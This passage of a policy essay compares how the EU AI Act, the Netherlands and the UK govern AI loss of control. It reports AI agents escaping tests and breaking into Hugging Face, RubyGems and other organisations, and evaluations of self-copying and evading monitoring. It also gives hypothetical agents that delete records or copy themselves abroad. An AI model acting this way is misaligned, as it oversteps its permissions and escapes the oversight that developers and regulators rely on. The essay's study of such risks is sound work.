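Carey argues that the concept of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it removes, because the law has to rely on scientific knowledge that barely exists. Even settled knowledge can change, and Carey gives the example of the EU's rules on mesh size in fishing nets. Lawmakers wrote them so that small fish would escape and stocks would recover, but scientists later found that taking the large fish left a genetically poorer stock behind.

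The computing threshold has a similar weakness. It is based on the assumption that more training means more risk, but a smaller model could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, and developers can improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The Commission may change the figure, but only after seeing what newer models do. Carey concludes that lawmakers appear to have decided which risks matter but have put off that decision.

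This criticism is fair if the threshold is treated as a measure of danger, but lawmakers set it for the narrower purpose of deciding whose models deserve a closer look. For loss of control, it probably serves that purpose well enough for now. The models that broke out of tests in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose leading models are almost certainly far above the threshold. It would work less well if small developers learned to produce the same capabilities with much less computation.

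Carey's second objection is that lawmakers have let the companies that create the risk help to define it. Companies will tend to prefer risks that their engineers can measure. In the Code's third draft, risks to fundamental rights had moved to a list for "potential consideration", while the selected risks stayed compulsory. This preference may have favoured including loss of control, because engineers can build a test for whether a model evades monitoring, whereas few would know how to test its effect on a country's democracy. If so, the Code has moved attention towards misalignment and away from some slower harms to society.

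The third objection concerns the line between models and systems. The provider of a model must address systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, but a company that builds a system on that model may have little more than transparency duties, unless the system's use is high-risk. Carey calls this a regulatory "blind spot", because a model can't do anything until somebody puts it into a system.

The blind spot matters for loss of control because customers often decide an agent's permissions. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus on deployment conditions like these, since nobody yet understands capabilities and propensities well enough. If an insurance company lets an agent pay claims and edit its own instructions, the model's provider may never find out. The Code's drafters tried to narrow the gap by asking providers to consider the systems that companies can be expected to build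 the model into, but this leaves out systems that providers cannot foresee.

Some failures also require more than one model. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren describes an experiment in which researchers combined two fairly safe models to write software with security holes. They succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent using either model alone. Signatories have to test whether a model tends to collude or coordinate badly with others, but Nugteren points out that such tests examine one model's tendencies and can't reveal what happens only when models from different companies interact. Carey accepts that there is no easy remedy, since heavier duties on the companies that build systems could overwhelm small firms and disperse responsibility.

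### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the panel of scientists until then. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), two months before it could begin enforcement. For most of that year, therefore, companies had a duty to address loss of control, but nobody had much power to check whether they did.

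Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office's staff is small for these powers. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

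In July 2026, shortly before these powers took effect, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public. They conclude that the Act required the company to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

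In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software to programmers. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the site stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal incident report, and adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. The legal definition of a serious incident lists results such as death, serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Four days without new accounts is hard to fit into that list, even though a regulator worried about loss of control would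 want to know about the behaviour that caused it. Californian law, by contrast, lists loss of control itself among the incidents that developers must report.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

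In October the Commission asked more pointed questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic's model had gained access to three of them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Among other things, officials wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

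Public accounts up to early December describe requests, warnings and an investigation, but no fine or recall. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company. But as late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

### Whether a product law can see misalignment

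The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models show that a product law can cover misalignment at least in part, even if its officials look for defects in goods with a known purpose. Loss of control meets the test for a governed risk: the provider has a duty to address it, the duty applies when a model is classified as posing systemic risk under the Act, and the AI Office checks compliance. The same Act regulates hiring tools and AI in medical devices.

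How lawmakers did this supports a narrower version of the suspicion. They set aside the idea of intended purpose, rather than stretching it to cover misaligned models, and wrote new rules about capabilities, with a threshold based on computation and criteria that include autonomy. The product rules alone would probably still have missed the problem, though ChatGPT's fame may explain the change as well as any new view of what AI is.

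The model rules also follow product law in being tied to the market. Under Article 1 of the Act, in Springlex's edition, they govern "the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models". The agents that escaped in 2026 were being tested. Constantin cites lawyers who say the research exemption in Article 2(8) puts those tests outside the AI Office's authority. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters presumably meant planned trials, not an agent escaping from a test.

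The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports its position that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The early deadline for notification supports this reading, as do the recitals on risks throughout a model's life. The Commission's case is strongest for a model that a company is preparing to sell, because the Act requires evaluations before release. It is weakest for a model that a company uses only internally, because under recital 97 the model duties should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could use such a model to write the code for its successor and argue that no duty had yet begun.

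Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on models still in testing. He draws a comparison with the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that a product left their control against their will. This defence is sensible for a stolen car part. If an AI agent escaped on its own, Gori asks whether the company need only say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. Article 55 allows the AI Office to examine those preventive measures, as long as the Act already applied to the model when it escaped.

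## The Netherlands: AI as a system technology and as strategic infrastructure

As in every EU country, officials in the Netherlands work with the AI Act's rules for products and general-purpose models. Since 2021, Dutch advisers and ministers have also called AI a "system technology", comparable to electricity, and some now call it strategic infrastructure. Both descriptions shift attention from single products to society as a whole, which makes the Netherlands a useful test of whether this wider view also includes AI systems that do things nobody intended.

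### The WRR's comparison with steam, electricity and the car

The term "system technology" comes from the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. The council presented its report on AI to the government in 2021, after interviewing more than 170 experts. The English edition, *Mission AI* by Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, appeared in 2023 without an update, so it describes what AI could do in 2021.

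Scholars call inventions such as the steam engine, electricity and the combustion engine "general purpose technologies". These technologies spread everywhere, keep improving, and make further inventions possible in other fields. The WRR found all three features in AI but preferred the word "system" for two reasons. AI depends on other technologies, such as chips, data and networks, much as a car needs petrol stations and roads. It also changes society as a whole, in ways nobody can list in advance.

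The history of earlier technologies supports this last point. People expected cars to make cities cleaner, because cars would replace horses and their manure. Cars also allowed people to live far from their work, and household appliances changed the position of women. Sheikh and colleagues conclude that a government can't manage AI by listing values such as privacy and transparency and then protecting each one. They propose five lasting tasks instead:

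- demystification: learning what AI is and can do, and correcting exaggerated hopes and fears
- contextualisation: making AI work in practice, which takes good data, trained staff and sometimes changes to the surroundings, such as road markings that a self-driving car can read
- engagement: involving citizens and civil society, who usually arrive later than governments and large companies
- regulation: writing rules for the technology, its use and its wider effects
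- positioning: deciding how the country competes and cooperates abroad

The car shows that regulating a new technology happens gradually. Number plates, driving tests, insurance, seat belts and airbags came one after another, and nobody could have planned them all when the first cars appeared. Even so, the WRR warns that if governments hesitate for too long, other parties will decide how society uses AI, and that will be almost impossible to reverse.

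This approach suits systemic risk in the ordinary sense because it leads officials to examine the concentration of power, the growth of surveillance and public bodies' dependence on commercial suppliers, which a test of one hiring tool would not reveal. It suits sudden failures less well. Governments learned to regulate cars through a long series of accidents, each of which harmed only a few people and let others learn from it. A loss of control over AI that was extremely damaging or impossible to reverse might not leave the same opportunity to learn.

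### Superintelligence as a myth

The WRR discusses superintelligence under demystification. Two of the "myths" that Sheikh and colleagues examine are that AI will soon equal humans and that a malign AI could turn against them. They trace the second through *Frankenstein* back to the Greek story of Prometheus, and object that it gives machines human traits, such as a lust for power, without good reason. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who points out that jet planes fly better than eagles but nobody expects them to carry off livestock, and who thinks people confuse intelligence with motivation.

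The discussion is more careful than the word "myth" suggests. Sheikh and colleagues agree with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the subject shouldn't be dismissed, because companies are spending heavily to build machines with human-level intelligence. They also explain clearly that a misaligned system can do harm without malice, by efficiently pursuing a badly chosen goal. One example, taken from Russell, is a program that selects social media posts to get as many clicks as possible. The program got more clicks by changing users than by showing them what they already liked. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so it steered users towards more extreme material.

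The Dutch government therefore had a good description of misalignment in 2021. But the description appeared in a chapter about public misunderstanding, which seems to have affected the remedy. Under demystification, the WRR recommends that the government learn about AI and improve the public's "AI literacy", beginning with registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. In Entman's terms, the problem is a mistaken belief and the remedy is information. Residents of Amsterdam can use a register to find out that their city enforces parking rules with an algorithm, but not whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching.

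Timing explains part of this. Sheikh and his co-authors thought human-level AI was far beyond the reach of existing methods and that all existing AI was "narrow", or limited to specific tasks. General-purpose models that write code, draft contracts and act as agents have since made that judgement outdated. According to the Kabinet's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, Sheikh has since taken a prominent role in the expert panel behind the international AI safety reports, which treat loss of control as a serious subject. His work shows that someone can see AI as a system technology and also pay attention to misbehaving models.

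The WRR believed that wording affects how people see AI, and it advised the government not to underestimate this effect. Officials first named SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, "Black Box", which may have encouraged the idea that nobody can understand AI. The council's advice also applies to the comparison with electricity, which makes AI sound like something that goes where people send it.

### "AI as normal technology" and the reply that electricity has no goals

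The best-known recent argument of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still be important.

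Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did in factories, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to adapt. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to turn these into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their layout around electricity, which took decades.

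They also consider catastrophic misalignment very speculative. They argue that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Even if a model's aims are wrong, developers can monitor it, limit what it can access and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

Critics reply that electricity has no goals, whereas an AI agent may look for a way around an obstacle because its developers trained it to finish tasks. The WRR's own definition of AI supports this objection. The council adopted the wording of an EU expert group, under which AI systems analyse their environment and take actions "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. That definition doesn't fit a combustion engine, so the historical comparison leaves out part of the WRR's own description of AI.

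Events in 2026 have strengthened this reply. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so ordinary organisations' slow adoption of AI made no difference. Slow adoption gives hospitals and banks time to prepare, but it has little effect on what happens on a developer's own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that better containment, one of the ordinary precautions they recommend, would have prevented the break-in. But their optimism then depends on developers taking those precautions and on somebody checking that they do.

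### The International AI Strategy of July 2026

On 3 July 2026 the government sent parliament its international AI strategy. *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* calls AI a *systeemtechnologie* in its first sentence, using the WRR's term. The WRR had used the term to stress how unpredictably AI would change society, but the strategy goes straight on to competitiveness, military capability and power between states. The cabinet's letter of December 2025 had already described AI as a key geopolitical technology and mentioned human-level AI as a prize in the race between the United States and China.

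The strategy has three aims. The first is to make the Netherlands and Europe more competitive in AI, for example by helping Dutch companies to export. The second is sovereignty, which means reducing risky dependence on foreign suppliers and securing access to the most advanced models. The strategy describes complete independence as neither feasible nor desirable and aims instead to make the Netherlands indispensable at certain points in the supply chain, as it already is through its semiconductor industry, which includes the chip-machine maker ASML. The third aim is responsible and safe use, which the government wants to promote through international norms, technical standards and the protection of human rights.

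The strategy's main list of AI's risks to society and security is one 80-word paragraph, with a footnote to the International AI Safety Report. The list roughly follows the Safety Report's division into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but it defines malfunctions much more narrowly, as systems that make errors or behave unpredictably. The Safety Report's malfunctions include loss of control, which the strategy never mentions. The strategy's two examples of systemic risk are the large amounts of energy and land that data centres use, and damage to human autonomy.

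A count of the Dutch text shows how much space each risk receives. The figures for the action plans are approximate because some passages cover several subjects.

| Risk | Words in the list of risks | Space in the plans for action |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 6 | about 140 words |
| Errors and unpredictable behaviour | 8 | none by name |
| Changes in warfare | 7 | about 140 words |
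| Energy and land use of data centres | 7 | about 80 words |
| Damage to human autonomy | 5 | four words, on excessive dependence on AI systems |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | not in the list | about 400 words, under one of the three aims |

The summary also lists dependence on foreign suppliers first among the risks, and it doesn't mention unpredictable behaviour. The paragraph after the list is almost the same length and is mostly about the market power of a few technology companies. This is roughly what one would expect from officials who think of AI as infrastructure and so notice who owns it, who can cut it off and how much electricity it uses.

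The word count needs some caution because it measures prominence, and a risk can receive little space because another law already deals with it. The strategy is also a foreign policy document and states that national measures fall outside its scope. In it, the government promises to help carry out the AI Act, work on technical safety standards and seek links with an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. Any of these could help with unpredictable behaviour without naming it. Even so, the strategy itself does not govern any of these risks, because it places no duties on companies. The government commits itself only to reporting to parliament on progress every two years.

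One plan could bring the infrastructure view closer to covering loss of control. The government is exploring "compute governance" with like-minded countries, meaning oversight of the powerful computing facilities that AI requires. Governments could, for example, require data centres to report very large training runs. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, and the Netherlands has unusual influence over the machines that make them. But the plan's stated purpose is to limit misuse and escalation. Inspectors looking for misuse would ask who was renting the computers and why, but to detect misalignment they would also have to examine what a legitimate developer's model was doing on them.

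### Two answers to parliament

In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for the digital economy, replied on 16 June that she expected AI to improve gradually, one task after another, and did not want to plan for any single scenario (Aerdts, 2026, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The government would follow developments closely and adjust its policy as the effects became clear. For regulation she pointed to the AI Act, and she said there is no limit at which AI development is banned.

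Her answer describes the Act accurately. Her point that providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks is relevant to the question, because under the Act those risks include loss of control, but she did not make that connection. Her examples of risky AI were systems that grade pupils and select job applicants, so she answered a question about machines that outthink people largely by discussing products with a known purpose. Following developments and adjusting later is a sensible way to deal with effects on jobs or schools, but it is a weaker plan for the committee's scenario, in which the system might be able to obstruct the adjustment.

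An earlier exchange, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), dealt with agents directly. A Christian Democrat member of parliament asked about autonomous AI assistants that make purchases and sign contracts for their users. Aerdts answered on 29 April that she shared experts' concerns. Users could lose control over an assistant's actions, and it could become unclear who is responsible for them. An assistant with access to many apps could also leak private data or let an attacker take over accounts.

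When Zwinkels asked whether existing rules were adequate, Aerdts sorted the assistants into the AI Act's categories. An assistant in a high-risk use, such as assessing pupils, must meet the high-risk requirements. If an assistant interacts directly with people, its provider must make clear to them that it is AI. The provider of the underlying model may have duties on systemic risk, and Aerdts acknowledged that far-reaching autonomy and the ability to operate other software could create such risks. She added that EU law on very large online platforms might also apply.

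Suppose someone lets an assistant manage the household's email and bank account and tells it to cut costs, and it cancels the home insurance. The Act does not class this as a high-risk use. A duty to tell the insurance company that it is corresponding with an AI does not help the owner, and one cancelled policy is hardly a systemic risk. For most private users, losing control of an assistant is therefore a named risk. Aerdts sensibly advised great restraint with experimental assistants such as OpenClaw and told people not to use them on systems that hold confidential data, but this advice places no duty on anyone.

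For high-risk uses, she relied heavily on human oversight, which means people must be able to understand, monitor and stop the system. The WRR had questioned this safeguard five years earlier. It argued that people who are used to an algorithm being right seldom challenge it, especially under pressure, and that the driver of a self-driving car can't be expected to react in time to prevent an accident, so the person remains responsible in name only. Although its report mostly compares AI to infrastructure, the WRR described the relative autonomy of AI systems as the main challenge in getting people and machines to work together, which is a concern about AI as an agent.

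### Blocked access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the United States imposed export controls on them. The Dutch government received no warning. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* (Aerdts, 2026), the state secretary explained on 30 June that the suspension had not put European companies behind American ones, because it applied to everyone, including Americans. By then the American government had allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to about 100 cybersecurity and infrastructure companies. The state secretary judged the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness to be small because good alternatives remained available, including open models that anyone can download.

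The interruption still made dependence much more concrete. On 31 August, after the restrictions had ended, Aerdts (2026) answered 23 further questions and confirmed that the Netherlands relies on American suppliers for the most advanced AI and that no European model matches Fable or Mythos. She listed plans for European computing centres, open language models and new investment bodies. She declined to discuss publicly how the government was preparing for another cut-off, but offered to inform parliament in confidence.

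According to the members of parliament who asked the questions, the immediate cause of the shutdown was a jailbreak, in which someone got around a model's safeguards. An official who thought of AI as a product would probably have asked first why those safeguards failed. Most of the 23 questions are instead about dependence, European alternatives and investment, and only a few deal with dangerous capabilities or safety testing. Both the members and the government focused on supply, but the members chose the subjects, so the government's answers alone can't show that its own classification directed its attention.

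Calling AI essential infrastructure did not guarantee funding for it, either. The government had told parliament in March that its budget had no room for the contribution needed to compete for one of Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". After the shutdown, it still preferred private companies to pay for such centres. It also had to consider an overloaded electricity grid, scarce land and a ban on very large data centres at new locations.

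### The case for regulating AI as infrastructure

*Samen, slimmer, sterker* ("Together, smarter, stronger"), a short unsigned paper dated 13 February 2026, makes the Dutch case for the infrastructure view most directly. Its favourable and detailed account of the Defence Ministry's data science centre may indicate where it came from, though this is a guess. Nothing in the paper identifies it as government policy, so it is evidence only that the idea was in circulation.

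*Samen, slimmer, sterker* (2026) argues that the Netherlands has plenty of good research but leaves too much of it in pilot projects. In its account, AI becomes valuable when many organisations use it, because their data and experience make the next application easier to build. It therefore calls on the government to invest in every layer that AI depends on, from electricity and chips to data, models and applications, and to train people to use them. It describes bans and ever more regulation as inadequate because technology keeps changing and laws are always slower.

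The paper's opening paragraph does mention autonomous systems that are hard to control, alongside disinformation, cyberattacks and the vulnerability of vital services, but the paper never returns to these systems specifically. The nearest thing to a remedy is its suggestion that researchers, users and supervisors work together from the start and test systems in realistic conditions. Such tests might well reveal an agent that ignores its instructions. But the paper doesn't say who would have to run them or who could stop the agent, because its recommendations are mostly about what the country should build.

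*Samen, slimmer, sterker* argues for investing in AI as infrastructure. The argument for regulating it as infrastructure is different, and stronger. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist in Granada, explains that a system becomes infrastructure when other organisations arrange their work around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. A model can meet all three conditions while passing every test of accuracy and fairness, so someone other than a product inspector should be required to plan for losing it.

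Herrera accepts that checks on individual systems remain indispensable and wants to add regulation of infrastructure to them. His central concern is "structural misalignment", in which investment, computing capacity, technical ability and productivity grow at different speeds. Investors might, for example, pay for far more data centres than businesses can profitably use. That is a real economic risk, but it is unrelated to "misalignment" in the AI safety sense, where a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.

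Dutch law already regulates AI as infrastructure to some extent. The Cybersecurity Act, in force since 15 August 2026, implements an EU directive that requires national authorities to supervise important organisations. Aerdts told parliament that organisations covered by the law, including central government and the operators of vital infrastructure, have a duty of care for their networks and information systems, which extends to any frontier models they use. They must analyse the risks, take suitable measures and have a continuity plan that covers a model suddenly becoming unavailable. Losing access to a model is therefore a governed risk for these organisations once they rely on it, and an authority can check whether they meet their duty.

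This law may also cover some misaligned behaviour, although Aerdts discussed it only in connection with a cut-off. If an electricity company lets an AI agent change its network settings, and the agent starts deleting records to finish faster, the agent endangers the security of the company's systems. The duty of care would plausibly require the company to restrict the agent's permissions. Infrastructure law could therefore close part of the gap the AI Act leaves between providers and their customers, because it places a duty on the organisation that controls the permissions.

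The law protects the networks and services of the organisations it covers, so it gives them little reason to ask what a model might do to anyone else. It doesn't require a developer abroad to find out whether its model tends to evade monitoring. An operator can keep a backup in case its model proves faulty, but a backup from a developer with similar training methods may have the same fault.

### The security services and a possible safety institute

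Dutch security agencies have mostly seen AI as a tool that hostile people use. In December 2024, the two intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator considered whether autonomous AI could gain control over people. According to *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (Nicolaï, 2026), they concluded that this was not yet a threat to national security and was very unlikely to become one. They expected the danger to come mainly from people who deliberately misuse AI.

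AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), a joint statement published in September by the civilian intelligence service, has the same emphasis. In it, seven organisations, including the police and the public prosecutor, warned that AI was making cyberattacks larger and more complex, and urged leaders of organisations to prioritise cybersecurity. The warning was justified, and better security also makes it harder for a runaway agent to break in, but the agencies' analysis begins with an attacker.

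Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, questioned that starting point in the same week. He asked five members of the government whether national security law was ready for a danger caused by a company's AI system acting autonomously, with no hostile person directing it. He also asked which Dutch and European bodies could detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately end such a danger, and which laws gave them that power. Finally, he asked whether the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had led the government to revise the 2024 assessment. His questions come close to the definition of a governed risk because they ask for a responsible body and a legal power.

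A Dutch AI safety institute could supply some of the missing expertise. In the July strategy, the government promised only to explore whether an institute was desirable and feasible. The AI Deltaplan, a 2025 plan by the Delta Institute to strengthen Dutch AI, had proposed an institute to inform politicians about AI's effects and safety. The parliamentary committee that questioned Aerdts in June said the Ministry of Economic Affairs had commissioned the plan. She replied that the national budget contained no money to carry it out. By the end of August, officials from several ministries were studying an independent institute modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, and expected advice in September. On 17 September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he wanted an AI safety institute, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026).

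In August Aerdts had put off deciding the institute's tasks and powers until after the advice. These matter more than its name. An institute that tests models could tell ministers about behaviour that no continuity plan would reveal, but developers would not have to admit its staff or act on their findings unless a law required it. The European Commission's AI Office has the main powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act, so a Dutch institute might be most useful as a source of evidence for it.

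The government published a broader vision on 6 November 2026. The Kabinet (2026) begins by warning that AI could profoundly change society, the economy and national security, and that present choices will determine how much influence the Netherlands keeps over the technology. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, describes a 28-page letter about gaining the benefits of AI, limiting reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security. The plan includes €120 million for AI infrastructure, safety and support for smaller businesses, according to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026). The spending plans now include safety, but IO+ describes the package's overall purpose as reducing dependence.

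## The United Kingdom: growth infrastructure and the AI Security Institute

The Dutch officials considering a safety institute in August 2026 took Britain's AI Security Institute as their model. The institute is a government research body that tests advanced AI, partly to find out whether it might escape human control. British ministers have also treated AI as infrastructure for economic growth, and have spent far more on computing power than on testing. Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was in charge of both. The British government probably knows more about misaligned AI than most governments, but it has been slow to turn that knowledge into duties for AI developers.

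### A definition based on autonomy, with regulation by use

British AI policy still rests largely on a white paper, a statement of government plans that precedes legislation. That paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), describes AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving it a fixed definition. Data Protection Report (2023), a law blog, explains that adaptivity means a trained system can find patterns its programmers never envisioned, and autonomy means some systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. According to JD Supra's *The UK's approach to AI*, the government thought this combination can make a system hard to explain, predict or control.

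Both characteristics describe an agent, but officials decided to regulate AI by its use rather than write rules about keeping it under control. In their example, a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop should face different rules from a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. DSIT relied on existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, rather than creating a new one. It asked them to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force at first. Each regulator had to judge the risks in its own field because DSIT drew up no list of high-risk uses.

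This arrangement suits the diagnostic chatbot, because the medicines regulator already knows how to assess medical devices, but it is less suited to the underlying model. If that model had learned to hide its mistakes from evaluators, each regulator would encounter the problem separately in the companies it supervised, and none would be responsible for examining the model itself. Officials mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence only briefly, as an example of an unlikely but high-impact risk.

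The white paper fits poorly with the idea that a classification determines which risks a government covers. DSIT defined AI partly by its autonomy but left nobody responsible for autonomous behaviour in general. The division of work among existing regulators affected which risks were covered more than the definition did.

In February 2024, the UK government published its response to comments on the white paper, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It grouped the government's concerns into harms to society, misuse, and "autonomy risks". Ministers expected every country to need legislation eventually, once people understood the risks better. Within a year, loss of control had moved from an aside to one of the main headings, but the response imposed no duty on developers.

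### Computing power, growth zones and data centres

In January 2025 the government published the investor Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025). Its three parts cover laying the foundations for AI, using it widely, and supporting British AI companies. Clifford was most concerned that Britain would end up buying AI from other countries without developing any of its own.

In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government accepted a target of increasing "sovereign" computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. It also promised a supercomputer to double the capacity of the national AI Research Resource, which serves researchers and smaller companies. It told Parliament that it would create AI Growth Zones, where data centres get better access to electricity and faster planning approval. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of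 the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

A year later there were five zones. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report lists £2 billion for computing capacity and up to £500 million for British AI companies. The figures that accompany it, in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic, include £68 billion of pledged investment and a rise in computing capacity from 2 to 21 exaflops in one year, with a target of 420. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If all 21 exaflops worked on one model at full speed, they would reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for closer scrutiny, in about five and a half days:

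10^25 ÷ (21 × 10^18) ≈ 476,000 seconds.

At 420 exaflops this would take less than seven hours. The comparison is rough, because real training is much less efficient and many users share these machines. Still, the British government has made a national target of large amounts of computation, which the EU treats as a reason to examine a developer.

Clifford's Action Plan also recommended that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI to bring innovation and growth. The law firm BCLP concluded in January 2025 that the government would mainly want AI regulation to support growth and investment, not hinder them. But Clifford also recommended that the government keep supporting and enlarging the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Though he thought of AI chiefly as infrastructure, he evidently also saw a reason to test models.

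Ministers had already designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, putting them in the same category as energy and water. They were worried about cyberattacks, IT failures and extreme weather. The designation gave the industry a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats and priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre, but it placed no legal duty on the companies.

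Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the bill would extend regulation to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and "critical suppliers" that regulators designate. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Policy Statement* (2025) proposed covering most data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt. It also proposed that organisations notify a regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours.

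These rules would govern some risks, including an attack that shuts down a data centre's cooling. They would be less useful against a misaligned model running inside the building. Suppose a company rents servers in the Lanarkshire growth zone for an AI agent, and the agent begins copying itself to computers abroad. The operator has an incident to report if the agent breaks into the data centre's own network. But if the agent uses only the connection its owner has paid for, the operator sees a customer sending a lot of data and would normally have nothing to report.

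### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. It first planned to test models for weak safeguards, effects on society, loss of control and dangerous abilities such as help with weapons. It also planned to do basic safety research and share information with other governments. Ministers said from the start that it was not a regulator.

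In February 2025, a month after the Action Plan, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute a few months later.

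All of Kyle's examples involve a person who uses AI to do harm, but the institute also worked on models that misbehave without anyone's encouragement, a risk the Dutch security agencies tended to neglect. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It continued to test whether models could copy themselves to other computers, which would make them much harder to switch off.

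The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models' success rate on tests of self-copying rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. These were simplified tests of separate steps, and a model that passes them might well fail against real security. They also measured what a model can do when asked, and that ability is only one of the conditions for loss of control. Even so, few other governments had evidence of this kind.

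The new name narrowed the institute's work on bias but not its work on loss of control. A hiring tool that discriminates against parents became more clearly a matter for the equality and data protection regulators. Kyle's announcement may have reflected a change in political priorities more than it caused one. The scientists who worked on loss of control already had posts, test software and agreements with developers, and the new name gave them no reason to stop.

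In 2025 the institute said its funding was £66 million a year. Over five years that would come to £330 million, roughly a sixth of the £2 billion for computing capacity. The comparison is imperfect because supercomputers are expensive and safety researchers also use them. The institute has a large staff by international standards, with more than 100 technical specialists, roughly three times the staff of the AI Office's unit for evaluating models.

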